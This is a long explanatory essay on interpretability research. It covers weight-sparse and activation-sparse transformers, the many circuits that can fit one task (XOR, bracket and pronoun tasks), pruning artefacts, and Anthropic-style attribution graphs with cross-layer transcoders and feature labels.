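The circuit that tracks a variable's type works in two steps. When the code contains "current = set()", one head copies the variable's name onto the word "set()". When "current" appears again later, a second head uses the name to find that word and copies the type forward. Gao and colleagues say they are confident about the string circuit and reasonably confident about the bracket circuit. They say only that they believe the model tracks types this way, and they present this circuit as partly interpretable. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through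 sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for a wider audience, also says that explanations of the harder behaviours are partial but can still predict what the model does.

### Units that need more than on and off

The depth signal in the bracket circuit carries information in its size. One node has three meaningful levels, for text outside a list, inside one list and inside a nested list. A label such as "inside a nested list" misses this because it suggests a unit that is either on or off. Other signals grow steadily through a text, which makes a head attend more to recent words. A full explanation of such a unit has to include how strongly it responds as well as when.

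To measure how often this matters, Gao and colleagues forced every node in a circuit to take only two values and checked whether the circuit still worked. It often did, though the results were noisy. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed generally helped. At a fixed width, models with more nonzero weights generally worked better with two-valued nodes, but models with fewer had smaller circuits. Removing weights can therefore leave a circuit with fewer edges but nodes that are harder to describe.

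They also report that many circuits, especially those for harder tasks, contain polysemantic nodes. A concept may be spread over several nodes that each do other jobs too, though this happens much less than in dense models. They suggest two possible reasons. Their models may be too narrow, since they are thousands of channels wide while the largest dictionaries of learned features have millions of entries. Or a small amount of superposition may be an efficient way to compute, in which case training would tend to bring it back.

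### Describing one weight at a time

A weight in the string circuit may do something else on code without strings. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) tested whether a short description could specify when a single weight matters across all the text a model normally sees.

They set the weight to zero and found the places in a large sample of text where the model's predictions changed most. A language model read those places and wrote many candidate rules as short Python programs. One rule for a weight in the OpenAI model was that the current word is "import" or "from".

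To score a rule, they zeroed the weight, restored it only where the rule applied, and measured how much of the increase in loss this removed. They then restored it only where the rule didn't apply. Suppose zeroing the weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it at "import" and "from" removes 0.0009 of that increase, and restoring it everywhere else removes 0.0001, the rule accounts for 90% of the weight's effect. A rule passes if the first restoration removes at least 75% of the increase and the second removes at most 25%. The rule also can't apply to more than half of the text, which excludes rules that work by covering nearly everything.

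The abstract reports that 17% to 35% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models are interpretable, compared with 5% to 9% in two dense models. These figures count rules that pass on one new sample of text, which a poor rule can do by luck. A stricter count includes only weights whose scores stay clearly above those of an uninterpretable weight when the sample changes. By that count, the shares are 15% in OpenAI's model and 9.6% in a sparse model that Drori trained on simple stories, compared with 1.5% in a dense model trained on the same stories and 0.4% in Pythia-70M. The fairest comparison is between the two story models, and the sparse one's share is about six times the dense one's.

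Using a different language model to write the rules changed the shares by up to about 30 percentage points, but the four models stayed in the same order, so the sparse models kept their advantage. The results also depend on what the rules can refer to. For one weight in the string circuit, no rule about the current word alone worked, because a quote mark can open a string or close one. When the rules could refer to the previous eight words, one rule passed easily. Some of the weights that failed may therefore have a simple role that these rules can't express.

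Even so, about 85% of the weights in the best model have no description that passes the strict test. A description that passes covers only when a weight matters. A reader could know that a weight matters at the word "import" and still not know what the neuron does with the signal it receives.

### Eight active neurons out of 8,192

Sparse weights are one way to make a network specialise while it trains. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) instead keeps the weights dense and limits how many neurons can be active. Its main model has five layers and was trained on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, and for each word only the eight most active keep their values.

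These neurons are much easier to label than those of an ordinary model. A language model described each of 100 random neurons from the words that activate it most, then used the description to guess whether the neuron would be active on new examples. It was right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model, 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss, and 66.7% for a dense model with the same number of neurons. Random guessing would give 50%. Limiting activity therefore helped far more than adding neurons.

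In Korznikov and colleagues' main example, the model completes "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" with "eat" at a probability of 98%. Eleven neurons keep 95% of that probability when all the others are set to zero. Some respond to single words such as "something", others to hunger or to a named character, and the last few promote verbs and the word "eat". When the researchers set the hunger neuron to minus five times its normal activation, the probabilities of "eat", "eating" and "ate" fell, while those of unrelated verbs such as "spin" rose.

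Korznikov and colleagues repeated the search on 15 more prompts. Fifteen of the 16 circuits reached 95% within a limit of 50 neurons, with a median of 12. In a harder test, they removed the circuits, and for six of the 15 new prompts the model kept between 33% and 91% of its original probability. In the most extreme case, three neurons were enough to predict "mirror", but the model still predicted it almost as well without them. They attribute this to redundant pathways, so a list of three neurons leaves out most of the ways the model could have reached its answer.

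The eleven neurons in this circuit are not directly comparable to the nine edges in the string circuit. Each neuron in the story model has 256 input weights and 256 output weights, so the eleven neurons have 5,632 weights in total, and the edges in the diagram summarise how one neuron influences another. The circuit also contains only MLP neurons, although the model needs attention to carry "hungry" to the end of the sentence. It explains one prediction on one prompt, whereas the string circuit is meant to cover every string in the task.

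The story model's units are already fairly clear, so researchers can use it to check whether other methods recover them. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer, giving each the right number of features and the right number active at once. They then compared each neuron's true output direction with the closest direction the method had learned, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The transcoder averaged 0.71. The SAE averaged only 0.46, even though its central assumption, that the layer's output is a sum of a few fixed directions, was exactly true in this model. The story model is tiny, but this result is a reason for caution about the SAE features in circuits like those of Marks and colleagues.

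The researchers also trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer of 8,192. A typical dense neuron combined about 150 of the sparse ones. One dense neuron mixed sparse neurons for body parts and expressions of time with others for verbs after "they". The superposition hypothesis predicts this mixing when a network has too few neurons for its features, and the researchers could see which features each dense neuron combined.

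### What it costs to train this way

The story model needed MLP layers eight times as wide as those of a dense model with the same loss. Sparse weights add much more computation. Gao and colleagues estimate that their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability.

Some of that inefficiency comes from the hardware. AI chips are fast because they multiply large blocks of numbers, and nonzero weights scattered at random don't form blocks. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second in the circuits built to multiply blocks and about 60 trillion in the rest of the chip. Gao and colleagues think better software would help, but they argue that even chips designed for scattered weights couldn't make them as efficient as dense weights. They therefore don't expect anyone to train a leading model this way.

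Besides the expense, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports difficulty scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. Training on more text improved the models' predictions but generally made the circuits larger. Even on optimistic assumptions, the researchers expect circuits for complex behaviours in more capable models to be extremely large, and they allow that such models may do some things in ways that have no simple description. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, asked about this in response to a summary of the paper on the AI Alignment Forum. He pointed out that the machinery for a model's high-level goals presumably involves far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

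Their alternative is to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained a sparse model to match an existing dense model, along with a translator at each layer that converts activations between the two. They then gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quote and changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quote from double to single. After they translated this change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar change to a signal for lines that should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

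This shows that the dense model contains something corresponding to the sparse model's signal. It doesn't show that the dense model computes its answer with the same nine-edge circuit, since many different mechanisms could use a direction for the type of quote. Gao and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary.

Weight sparsity has so far produced a few circuits that a person can follow down to single weights, and in the bracket case an explanation good enough to predict surprising mistakes. Small circuits are still not easy to find. Deciding between "]" and "]]" is trivial for a programmer, but researchers needed examples of the task, a day's work and some manual simplification to get from 1,500 connections to a drawing with four.

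## Small circuits that are not unique or not used by the model

The search that found the nine-edge string circuit returns only one circuit. A person who can follow that circuit still doesn't know whether a different one would fit just as well, or whether the full model gets its answers the same way. In a very small network, researchers can count the circuits that fit by testing every possible circuit.

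### Eighty-five circuits for one logic gate

XOR is a logic function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute it. This network has 18 connections, and keeping some while deleting the rest gives 2^18, or 262,144, possible circuits. They ran each circuit on its own and called it perfect if it gave the right answer on all the test data. One trained network contained 85 perfect circuits.

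They then tried to interpret every neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. For each neuron, they looked for a cutoff where counting activations above it as 1 and those below it as 0 would reproduce a gate's output. When several gates fitted, they continued to the next layer with each one separately. The perfect circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

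Another network of the same size shows why so many interpretations are possible. One neuron in its first hidden layer is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one input is 1, and least active when both are. With a cutoff of −0.003, the neuron computes NAND, which gives 0 only when both inputs are 1. With a cutoff of 0.321, it computes NOR, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 0. The neuron has three levels of activity, so no label with only two can describe it. The depth signal in the bracket circuit had the same problem.

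Other interpretations differ only in cases that never occur. In one circuit of this network, the output neuron receives signals from two neurons, which I'll call P and Q. It could be computing "not P" or "Q and not P":

| Inputs to the network | P | Q | "Not P" | "Q and not P" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One is 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No input produces this | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

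The total therefore overstates how many substantially different procedures fit. But the output depends on Q under only one of these two descriptions, so someone who wanted to edit the network would need to know which is right. Setting both P and Q to 0 would help to decide, but the researchers' criterion for a valid interpretation uses only values that occur naturally.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that carry out its steps. One algorithm for XOR computes "A or B" and "not both", then combines them. To test whether some neurons hold the value of "A or B", the researchers replaced those neurons' activations with the ones from a different input, made the same swap in the algorithm, and compared the outputs. They tried two algorithms and found 159 ways of matching steps to neurons that passed every such test, including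 at least one for each algorithm.

When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. These are undercounts because the researchers only tried circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network. The number fell when they trained one network to compute several gates at once, up to four. A network with more to do may have less spare capacity for alternative circuits, so there is some reason to hope that the problem is milder in models that do many things.

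They could not list every circuit in a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers, which have three neurons each. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers can be combined with each of these, so if there is at least one, the whole network has at least 3,209.

### Trying to break the tie

Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the sparsest circuits that fit did not single out one explanation in their experiments. They also ask why a completely different explanation should be rejected for having one extra node. *How far can observation take us*, part of a series of LessWrong posts on the same problem, reports circuits with perfect accuracy and the same number of edges but different connections.

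The post then tries to choose between two XOR circuits, numbered 34 and 44, by testing them on more inputs. With added noise, circuit 44 seemed to follow the full network's raw output more closely when both inputs were 0, but circuit 34 agreed with the network's final answers more often. Inputs far outside the training range, such as 0 and 10 in place of 0 and 1, didn't settle the choice either. In a network trained without noise, one circuit tolerated noise better while another did better outside the training range.

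Changing activations inside the network helped a little in choosing between the circuits. When the researchers set neurons that circuit 34 shares with the full network to other ordinary values, the circuit's output changed in nearly the same way as the network's. Circuit 44 matched the network slightly less well. But when they forced neurons outside the circuits to extreme values, the full network's output changed and neither circuit could explain the change. The researchers prefer circuit 34 but are not convinced by it. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, the next post in the series, turns to counterfactual tests that treat the whole circuit as one component.

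Having many valid explanations need not be a problem if they all make correct predictions and allow people to control the network. Méloux and colleagues consider this view and compare it to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world in different terms but predict identical results. But the XOR circuits make identical predictions only on the inputs used to select them. When the inputs changed, the circuits in the LessWrong posts disagreed with the network and with one another.

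Larger models have the same problem. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, cite recent work that searched a language model for several circuits for one task, penalizing overlap, and found faithful circuits with different structures. They trained their own transformers to write steps of formal proofs, then compared the circuits of a dense model with those of one in which 75% of the weights were zero. Many attention heads had tied scores, and a fixed rule for breaking ties can pick the same heads in both models just because of their place in the list. When the researchers compared the ten highest-scoring heads in each model, the two models shared many heads under a fixed rule but far fewer when they broke ties at random. The overlap between groups of connections was low throughout, sometimes close to chance.

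### Circuits in random weights

A search can also find a circuit for something the network never learned. Work from around 2019 and 2020 found that a network with random, untrained weights can do well on vision tasks if a search finds the right parts to remove. As in the random networks that Khan and colleagues pruned, all the information about the task comes from the choice of which parts to keep.

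A random network can do this because it contains so many combinations of weights. Suppose a calculation needs a weight of 0.37, and the random network can add the outputs of any of five weights, 0.81, −0.52, 0.10, −0.35 and 0.64. Keeping the first three gives 0.39. Five weights have only 32 subsets, but twenty have more than a million, so the best sum quickly gets very close to the target as weights are added. Pensia and colleagues used this idea in 2020 to prove that the random network needs to be larger than the one it imitates by only a logarithmic factor.

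Wen, Liu and colleagues extended the proof to transformers in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023). They showed that if a random transformer has four times as many layers as a target transformer and enough extra width, then with high probability one can delete weights from the random transformer until it approximates the target. The target can be any transformer whose weights are not too large.

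The proof uses half of the random transformer's layers for the computation. The other half pass their inputs on almost unchanged, and they can be at any depth, so any one weight matrix that someone chooses to inspect can belong to one of them. Two pruned networks can then compute entirely different functions even though that matrix is identical in both, and someone who studied only that matrix could not tell them apart.

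The theorem shows that such networks exist, but not that training produces them. It also applies only to inspecting parts separately, which is what "myopic" means in the title. Wen and colleagues say their results don't contradict research that works out a circuit for a particular model. But the theorem and the vision experiments show that if the search could choose from a very large number of parts, a pruned network's good performance is weak evidence about what the network did before pruning.

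### Solving brackets with any attention pattern

Wen and colleagues also asked what attention patterns reveal about trained models. They used Dyck languages, which consist of correctly matched brackets of several types, such as "[()]" but not "([)]". They limited how deeply the brackets could be nested. To predict which closing bracket comes next, a model needs to know the most recent unmatched opening bracket. Someone inspecting the model might therefore expect an attention head to attend to that bracket.

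They proved that a two-layer transformer can solve the task without doing this. Under some technical assumptions, it predicts correctly at every length only if the contributions of the two brackets in each matched pair to the attention layer's output cancel out. Otherwise the remainders can add up, because a text can contain any number of matched pairs. Suppose each pair leaves a remainder of 0.1, and the signal for the unmatched bracket has size 3. After 1,000 pairs, the remainders add up to 100. Layer normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size, then shrinks everything together, and the signal is only about 3% of the result.

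This condition puts almost no restriction on the attention pattern. A head can even attend equally to every earlier bracket. In "[()", the contributions of "(" and ")" can cancel, leaving only the information that "[" is still open. When the researchers forced attention to be uniform and trained the rest of the model, it was more than 99% accurate, even though its attention pattern contained no information about brackets.

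Ordinary training also produced many different patterns. The researchers trained two-layer models with one attention head per layer, and all of them predicted the closing bracket correctly at least 97% of the time on sequences like those in training. The average difference between patterns across 40 random starting points was 2.20 or 2.27, depending on whether the model received position information, compared with 2.85 for completely random patterns. It fell to 0.24 when the researchers restricted the first layer to one fixed way of representing each bracket, so some of the variety depends on how much freedom the rest of the model has.

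An attention pattern can also look meaningful without explaining how the model does its task. The researchers trained a one-layer model to copy its input, and it reached more than 90% accuracy. Its attention seemed to go only to closing brackets. The label "attends to closing brackets" would be correct for this head, but it wouldn't explain how the model copies, because a transformer can carry each symbol forward through the residual stream without using attention.

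How well matched pairs of brackets cancelled did predict success on much longer sequences, and this property depends on several parts of the model together. Models trained with a penalty that encouraged this cancellation did better on sequences of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length.

### A circuit for a nonsense task

In February 2026, Drori tested whether Gao and colleagues' pruning method could produce circuits that the model doesn't use. Drori trained weight-sparse models on simple stories and extracted circuits for three tasks. But Drori set removed nodes to zero instead of to their average values, because this usually gave much smaller circuits at the same loss.

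In one task, the model completes sentences like "when Leo went outside," with "he" or "she", depending on the name. Drori then replaced the correct answers with nonsense, using "is" for male names and "when" for female names. No model trained on stories would have learned this rule, but the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with more than 95% accuracy. The ordinary pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

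A search can find a 30-node circuit for a behaviour the model doesn't have, because it chooses those 30 nodes from a large number. If a model had 10,000 nodes, there would be more than 10^87 ways to choose 30 of them. The nonsense task is also easy, because the model already distinguishes male names from female ones. The search only needs to find nodes that carry this information and happen to make "is" more likely in one case and "when" more likely in the other.

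The nonsense circuit was three times larger, which is somewhat reassuring, as Drori says. This suggests judging a circuit for a real task by comparing its size with that of a circuit for a similar task that the model can't do. If the two were about the same size, the real task's circuit would be poor evidence that the model performs the task that way. However, Drori reports only one nonsense task, so it is unclear how much the difference in size varies across tasks.

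### Nodes that change meaning

Drori's other tests compared the pruned model with the original on tasks that the original can do. In one circuit for the ordinary pronoun task, all the attention nodes belong to a single head, which in the original model attends strongly from the last word to the name. The circuit contains none of the nodes that compute this attention, so its head attends equally to every word.

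The circuit still works because it includes only value nodes that are strongly active on names and almost inactive on other words, so averaging over the whole sentence passes on almost only information about the name. This resembles how the bracket models of Wen and colleagues work with uniform attention. But the original model did pick out the name, so anyone who read the circuit would miss a crucial part of what the model does.

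Some nodes also mean different things before and after pruning:

| Node | In the pruned model | In the original model |
|---|---|---|
| In the first layer, for a simplified name task | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
| In attention output, for the same task | At the last word, depends on the gender of the first name | At the last word, doesn't depend on the first name |
| In MLP output, for predicting question marks | Negative on questions, near zero elsewhere | Doesn't distinguish questions at the end of a sentence |

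These labels accurately describe the pruned model, and most readers would call its nodes interpretable. But pruning can change a node's activations by removing other nodes that fed into it. So to check a label, researchers have to look at the node's activations in the intact model on the same inputs.

### A hundred searches for one task

Drori's simplified name task has sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Rita urged", which the model should continue with "him" because the pronoun refers to Leo. Every sentence used in the search for a circuit contained one male and one female name, so a circuit could get them right either by matching the pronoun to the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The second method fails when both names have the same gender. For example, it would answer "her" if Jose replaced Rita.

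The largest model answered correctly 89% of the time when the genders differed and 81% of the time when they were the same, so it must have relied mainly on the first name. Drori ran the search 100 times with different random starting points and data orders, and 77 runs reached the required loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave almost no probability to the right pronoun when the two names had the same gender. They followed the wrong rule, although they scored well on the sentences used in the search.

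The IOI circuits that Zhang and colleagues tested reproduced few of the model's errors, whereas these circuits make errors that the model mostly avoids. The search could not identify the better rule because both rules gave the right answers on all of its data. Adding sentences with two male or two female names would have exposed the bad circuit, but choosing those sentences requires already knowing which alternative rule to look for. The runs differed only in their random choices, so a researcher who ran the search once could have found either rule.

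### How layer normalisation helps small circuits

Part of the problem comes from layer normalisation. Removing nodes makes the activations smaller, so the last normalisation step scales up what remains more than it would in the original model. A few nodes can therefore affect the answer much more than they did before pruning.

Suppose 50 nodes each add 0.1 to the signal for the right word, making 5 in total, and the whole activation has size 50. After normalisation, the signal is 5/50, or 0.1. Keeping only three of those nodes reduces the signal to 0.3. Suppose it also shrinks the whole activation to size 0.6. The normalised signal is then 0.5, five times as strong. The three nodes look sufficient, but in the original model they supplied only 6% of the signal.

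Drori tested this by recording the original model's scaling factors on each batch of text and using them in the pruned model. Circuits then needed many more nodes to reach the same loss, as this explanation predicts. Using the original factors did not reliably make circuits more faithful. On the name task, circuits from the largest model handled same-gender sentences better with the original factors, but circuits from a smaller model handled them worse. Drori warns that the difference between the two models may be due to luck in the settings chosen for each search.

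### Is the pruning method to blame?

Drori concludes that the pruning method is at fault, and that the results provide little evidence about whether training with few nonzero weights is a good idea. This limited conclusion seems right. The search doesn't change a sparse model's weights, and a better search could find better circuits in the same model. Drori's comparison of circuit sizes clearly favoured sparse models on two of the three tasks.

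But the evidence that sparse models are easier to understand relies on the size of the circuits that this search finds. If the model doesn't use some of those circuits, their sizes don't measure how much a person would have to read to understand the model. Drori therefore suggests repeating the comparison with a pruning method that selects for faithfulness. Sparse training might still do better, since each node in a sparse model has few connections whichever pruning method is used.

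The choice of ablation also limits what these results imply about the circuits that Gao and colleagues published. Drori now thinks that ablating with average activations might have given more faithful circuits, though the one for matching a pronoun to a name would have had about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues used averages, and their bracket circuit correctly predicted mistakes of the unpruned model. This is good evidence that the bracket circuit is faithful, but it doesn't show that the search usually finds faithful circuits.

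In a comment on Drori's post, a researcher who works on splitting a model's weights into simpler parts reported similar problems in that work. The commenter thinks that a search that can delete many nodes at once can get almost any result, because it can find deletions whose effects cancel. If one node outside a circuit adds 2 to the answer's score and another subtracts 2, deleting both leaves the score unchanged, so the circuit passes the test even though each node matters.

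Stochastic ablation would catch this by removing a random selection of the outside nodes each time. If each of the two nodes has a 50% chance of being removed, exactly one is missing half the time, and the score is then wrong by 2. Adversarial ablation searches for the selection that does the most damage. If a circuit keeps its score under every selection, the claim that the rest of the model doesn't matter is much stronger. The commenter says this also makes it unnecessary to fix the normalisation factors.

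An unrestricted adversary would be too strict, because it could make a faithful circuit fail by combining random noise in exactly the wrong way for one input. The commenter's group therefore requires the adversary to make one selection for a whole batch of inputs. This fix is plausible, but nobody in the discussion reports trying it on Drori's circuits.

A commenter also objected to Drori's comparison with random networks, arguing that anyone who searches enough scrap metal will eventually find a usable screw, but the screw's shape can still reveal its purpose. Someone can indeed learn how a pruned circuit works by studying it, whatever network it came from. But researchers usually want to know what the original network does, and finding a circuit by pruning doesn't show that the original network uses it.

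### Why a readable mistake costs more

People who can't read a circuit know that they don't understand the model, but one of Drori's wrong circuits gives readers a simple rule they can use to make confident predictions about new sentences. They would expect the model to fail whenever both names have the same gender, though it is right 81% of the time. They might then retrain the model unnecessarily to fix this supposed fault.

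A circuit can also leave out a step that the original model performs, as the pronoun circuit does. Someone checking for that step would then wrongly conclude that the model doesn't perform it. This matters most when people want to rule something out, such as the use of someone's gender in a decision. The search might have dropped the gender nodes only because the circuit could reproduce the answers without them, so their absence doesn't show that the model ignores gender.

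Researchers compare these methods by how small a circuit each can find at a given loss, and improving the methods on this measure can make such mistakes more common. Drori's switch to zero ablation did better on this measure but may have made the circuits less faithful. Small circuits are also easier to read and present, so a small, wrong circuit is more likely to be accepted than a correct one with a hundred nodes.

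A readable explanation does have the advantage of being easier to test. The rule about the second name makes a prediction that a few sentences about two men can refute, while a circuit of 100,000 edges makes no such prediction. But anyone who wants to rely on the explanation first has to test it on the original model, with inputs that the search did not use.

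## Attribution graphs with many labelled nodes

A search that rewards small circuits can return one that the model doesn't use, as it did for Drori's pronoun tasks. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method that starts with everything active in a model on a single prompt. They label the parts, discard those with little influence on the answer, and read what remains, which is often a graph of several hundred nodes. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

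### Features that write to many layers

Most of the nodes are features from a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). An ordinary transcoder imitates one MLP layer. In a CLT, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the outputs of that layer's MLP and every later MLP. The CLT is trained to reproduce the outputs of all the MLP layers while keeping few features active. The largest CLT for Haiku has 30 million features, and an average of 235 are active on each token (a word or part of a word).

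Language models often amplify a signal by repeating it in layer after layer, so the graph is shorter when each feature can write to many layers, as in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer had a path of length seven that consisted only of Copenhagen features. The CLT collapsed this path into features in the first layer. But the longer graph also had Copenhagen and Denmark features that activated each other in a chain, which doesn't appear in the CLT graph. If the model does work that way, the shorter graph is easier to read but less accurate.

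The CLT also reproduces the MLP layers imperfectly. In an 18-layer research model, replacing every MLP layer with the best CLT gave the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore add error nodes for each prompt they study.

### Edges that add up

They also fix the attention patterns and the scaling factors in layer normalisation at the values the model computed on that prompt. The rebuilt network then matches the model's activations and output exactly, though only on that prompt, and the only nonlinear step left is the threshold that a feature's input must pass before the feature becomes active. The edge from feature s to feature t has the strength

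A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the total weight of the direct routes from s to t. Adding up all the edges into a feature gives its input exactly.

Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" has a threshold of 4. It receives +3 from Texas features, +2 from features that promote naming a capital, and −0.5 from everything else. Its total input is 4.5, so it is active. Without the Texas features its input would be 1.5, and without the capital features it would be 2.5, so removing either group would turn it off. A reader who knows the threshold can work this out from the edges without running the model.

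These sums hold for only one prompt because w depends on attention. If a head gives 60% of its attention to "Dallas" on one prompt and 20% on another, whatever it carries from "Dallas" is a third as strong on the second.

### From millions of edges to a few boxes

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". The prompt has about ten tokens, so at an average of 235 active features per token, roughly 2,350 features would be active, with up to 2.8 million edges between them. This estimate fits the statement by Ameisen and colleagues that graphs can have millions of edges even for short prompts.

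The pruning method first estimates how much each node influences the answer. It ignores the signs of the edges and rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and a node's influence is the sum of the strengths of all its paths to the output. For example, suppose "say Austin" features supply 0.5 of the input to the output node, and Texas features supply 0.6 of the input to the "say Austin" features. The path from the Texas features through the "say Austin" features to the output then has a strength of 0.3. If the Texas features also supply 0.2 of the output node's input directly, their total influence is 0.5.

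By default, the program keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. For the Dallas prompt, that would be around 235 nodes and 5,500 edges. Ameisen and colleagues say that pruned graphs often have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, which is still too many to understand at once.

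The 80% is an arbitrary choice, and it strongly affects the size of the graph. They pruned the graph for one prompt, which asks the model to finish an acronym, at four different settings. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features and words still in the graph, with more weight on the nodes that matter most to the answer:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
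|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Researchers do the last reduction by hand. They label each feature by looking at the text that activates it and the words it promotes, then group features with similar roles into supernodes. In the graph for another acronym, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", three features respond to "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's initial D matters for the acronym, so the researchers combine the three into one box. The Dallas graph becomes a diagram with a handful of boxes, such as "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin", much like the groups that Arora and colleagues later made from Llama's neurons.

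### Texas, between Dallas and Austin

In the diagram, "Dallas" activates "Texas", and "capital" activates "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" then both activate "say Austin". The model therefore seems to work out the state and then its capital, instead of recalling a memorised sentence. But the graph also has direct positive edges from the "Dallas" features to the "Austin" ones, so a shortcut operates alongside the two steps, and an explanation that included only those steps would be incomplete.

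Lindsey and colleagues tested the account on Haiku itself by setting a group's features to a negative multiple of their normal activation. They had fixed the labels and groups before they saw the results. Inhibiting the "Dallas" group weakened the "Texas" and "say Austin" groups but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and hardly affected "Texas". When they inhibited "say a capital", the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

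The researchers then made a second graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found its California features. When they inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". This is the best evidence for the middle step, since the prompt still contained "Dallas" and had no mention of California. Replacing Texas with places that aren't US states also worked in some cases, but they had to activate the new features more strongly.

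Some of the other results are weaker evidence than they appear. The experiments keep attention fixed, and a feature acts on the features directly downstream through the same weights that define the edges, so inhibiting it lowers them almost automatically. Only the effects several steps away could easily have turned out differently, and Lindsey and colleagues regard the change in the model's answer as the most important. They also had to inhibit features well past zero to change the answers, which Ameisen and colleagues suspect is because the features capture only part of each mechanism.

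### Why more nodes can be easier to read

A pruned attribution graph can have roughly ten times as many nodes and edges as the name circuit in GPT-2 small, which has 26 heads and 1,041 edges, but it can still be easier to read. A reader can look up what activates a feature before knowing anything about the circuit, whereas Wang and colleagues had to design experiments to learn what each class of head did. The edges into a feature also add up to its input, so a reader can start with the largest few and see how much the rest contribute. Ameisen and colleagues point out that circuits found by patching activations generally lack edge weights of this kind.

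The comparison makes the attribution graph look slightly better than it should, because Wang and colleagues offered their 26 heads as an explanation of a whole task, while the graph explains one word on one prompt.

Ameisen and colleagues also checked how well the edges predict the model's behaviour. Across 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and measured the effect on the features downstream. The rank correlation between the influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72. They also made the same change to the model and to its rebuilt version. One layer later, the directions of the resulting changes matched fairly well, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers, so a single edge is more trustworthy than a long chain of them.

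### Labels that don't predict

Both advantages depend on the labels. The Anthropic researchers generally found labels written by people more reliable than automatic ones, but when they studied addition, where they could check a feature on every possible problem, they found that they had mislabelled many features themselves. One that seemed to detect sums ending in 5 really detected a number ending in 6 added to one ending in 9.

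*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, shows the same problem on the greater-than task, which Hanna and colleagues had already studied in GPT-2 small. Goodfire trained a CLT with 589,824 features on that model and built a graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". In its examples, the feature with the most influence on the answer "18" is active on the later years in passages full of dates, including one date in Roman numerals, so a reader would reasonably label it "greater than".

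The researchers then changed the start year and measured which answers the feature promoted. It mostly promoted large numbers, especially those above 60, whatever the start year was. With a start year of 1790, it would still promote 62. Goodfire says the reason is unclear and suggests that the feature may behave differently when combined with others. Another feature affected the answer only when the last two digits of the start year were between 6 and 14, and it promoted numbers from about 10 to 30. Several such features together could compare two years, as Hanna's neurons do, but none of them means "greater than" by itself.

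A label can also be true but irrelevant. One of the Texas features in the Dallas graph is active on text about law and government in Texas, but the law has nothing to do with finding the capital. Some groups also contain polysemantic features. In a graph about which sport Michael Jordan plays, Ameisen and colleagues put a feature in the "Michael Jordan" group although it responds more strongly to the word "synergy". This grouping is harmless if the reader is interested only in this prompt.

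### The next prompt

People usually want to know what a model will do on prompts they haven't examined. The Oakland graph had the same structure as the Dallas one, which is encouraging, but the features often differ between prompts. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a LessWrong post, reports that in graphs for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, about 64% of features carried over between prompts that differed only in the place or thing they were about. The figure was 80% to 92% in early layers and 0% to 50% in late ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found that no feature was active on all twelve, so a node labelled "say during" on one prompt can be missing from the next.

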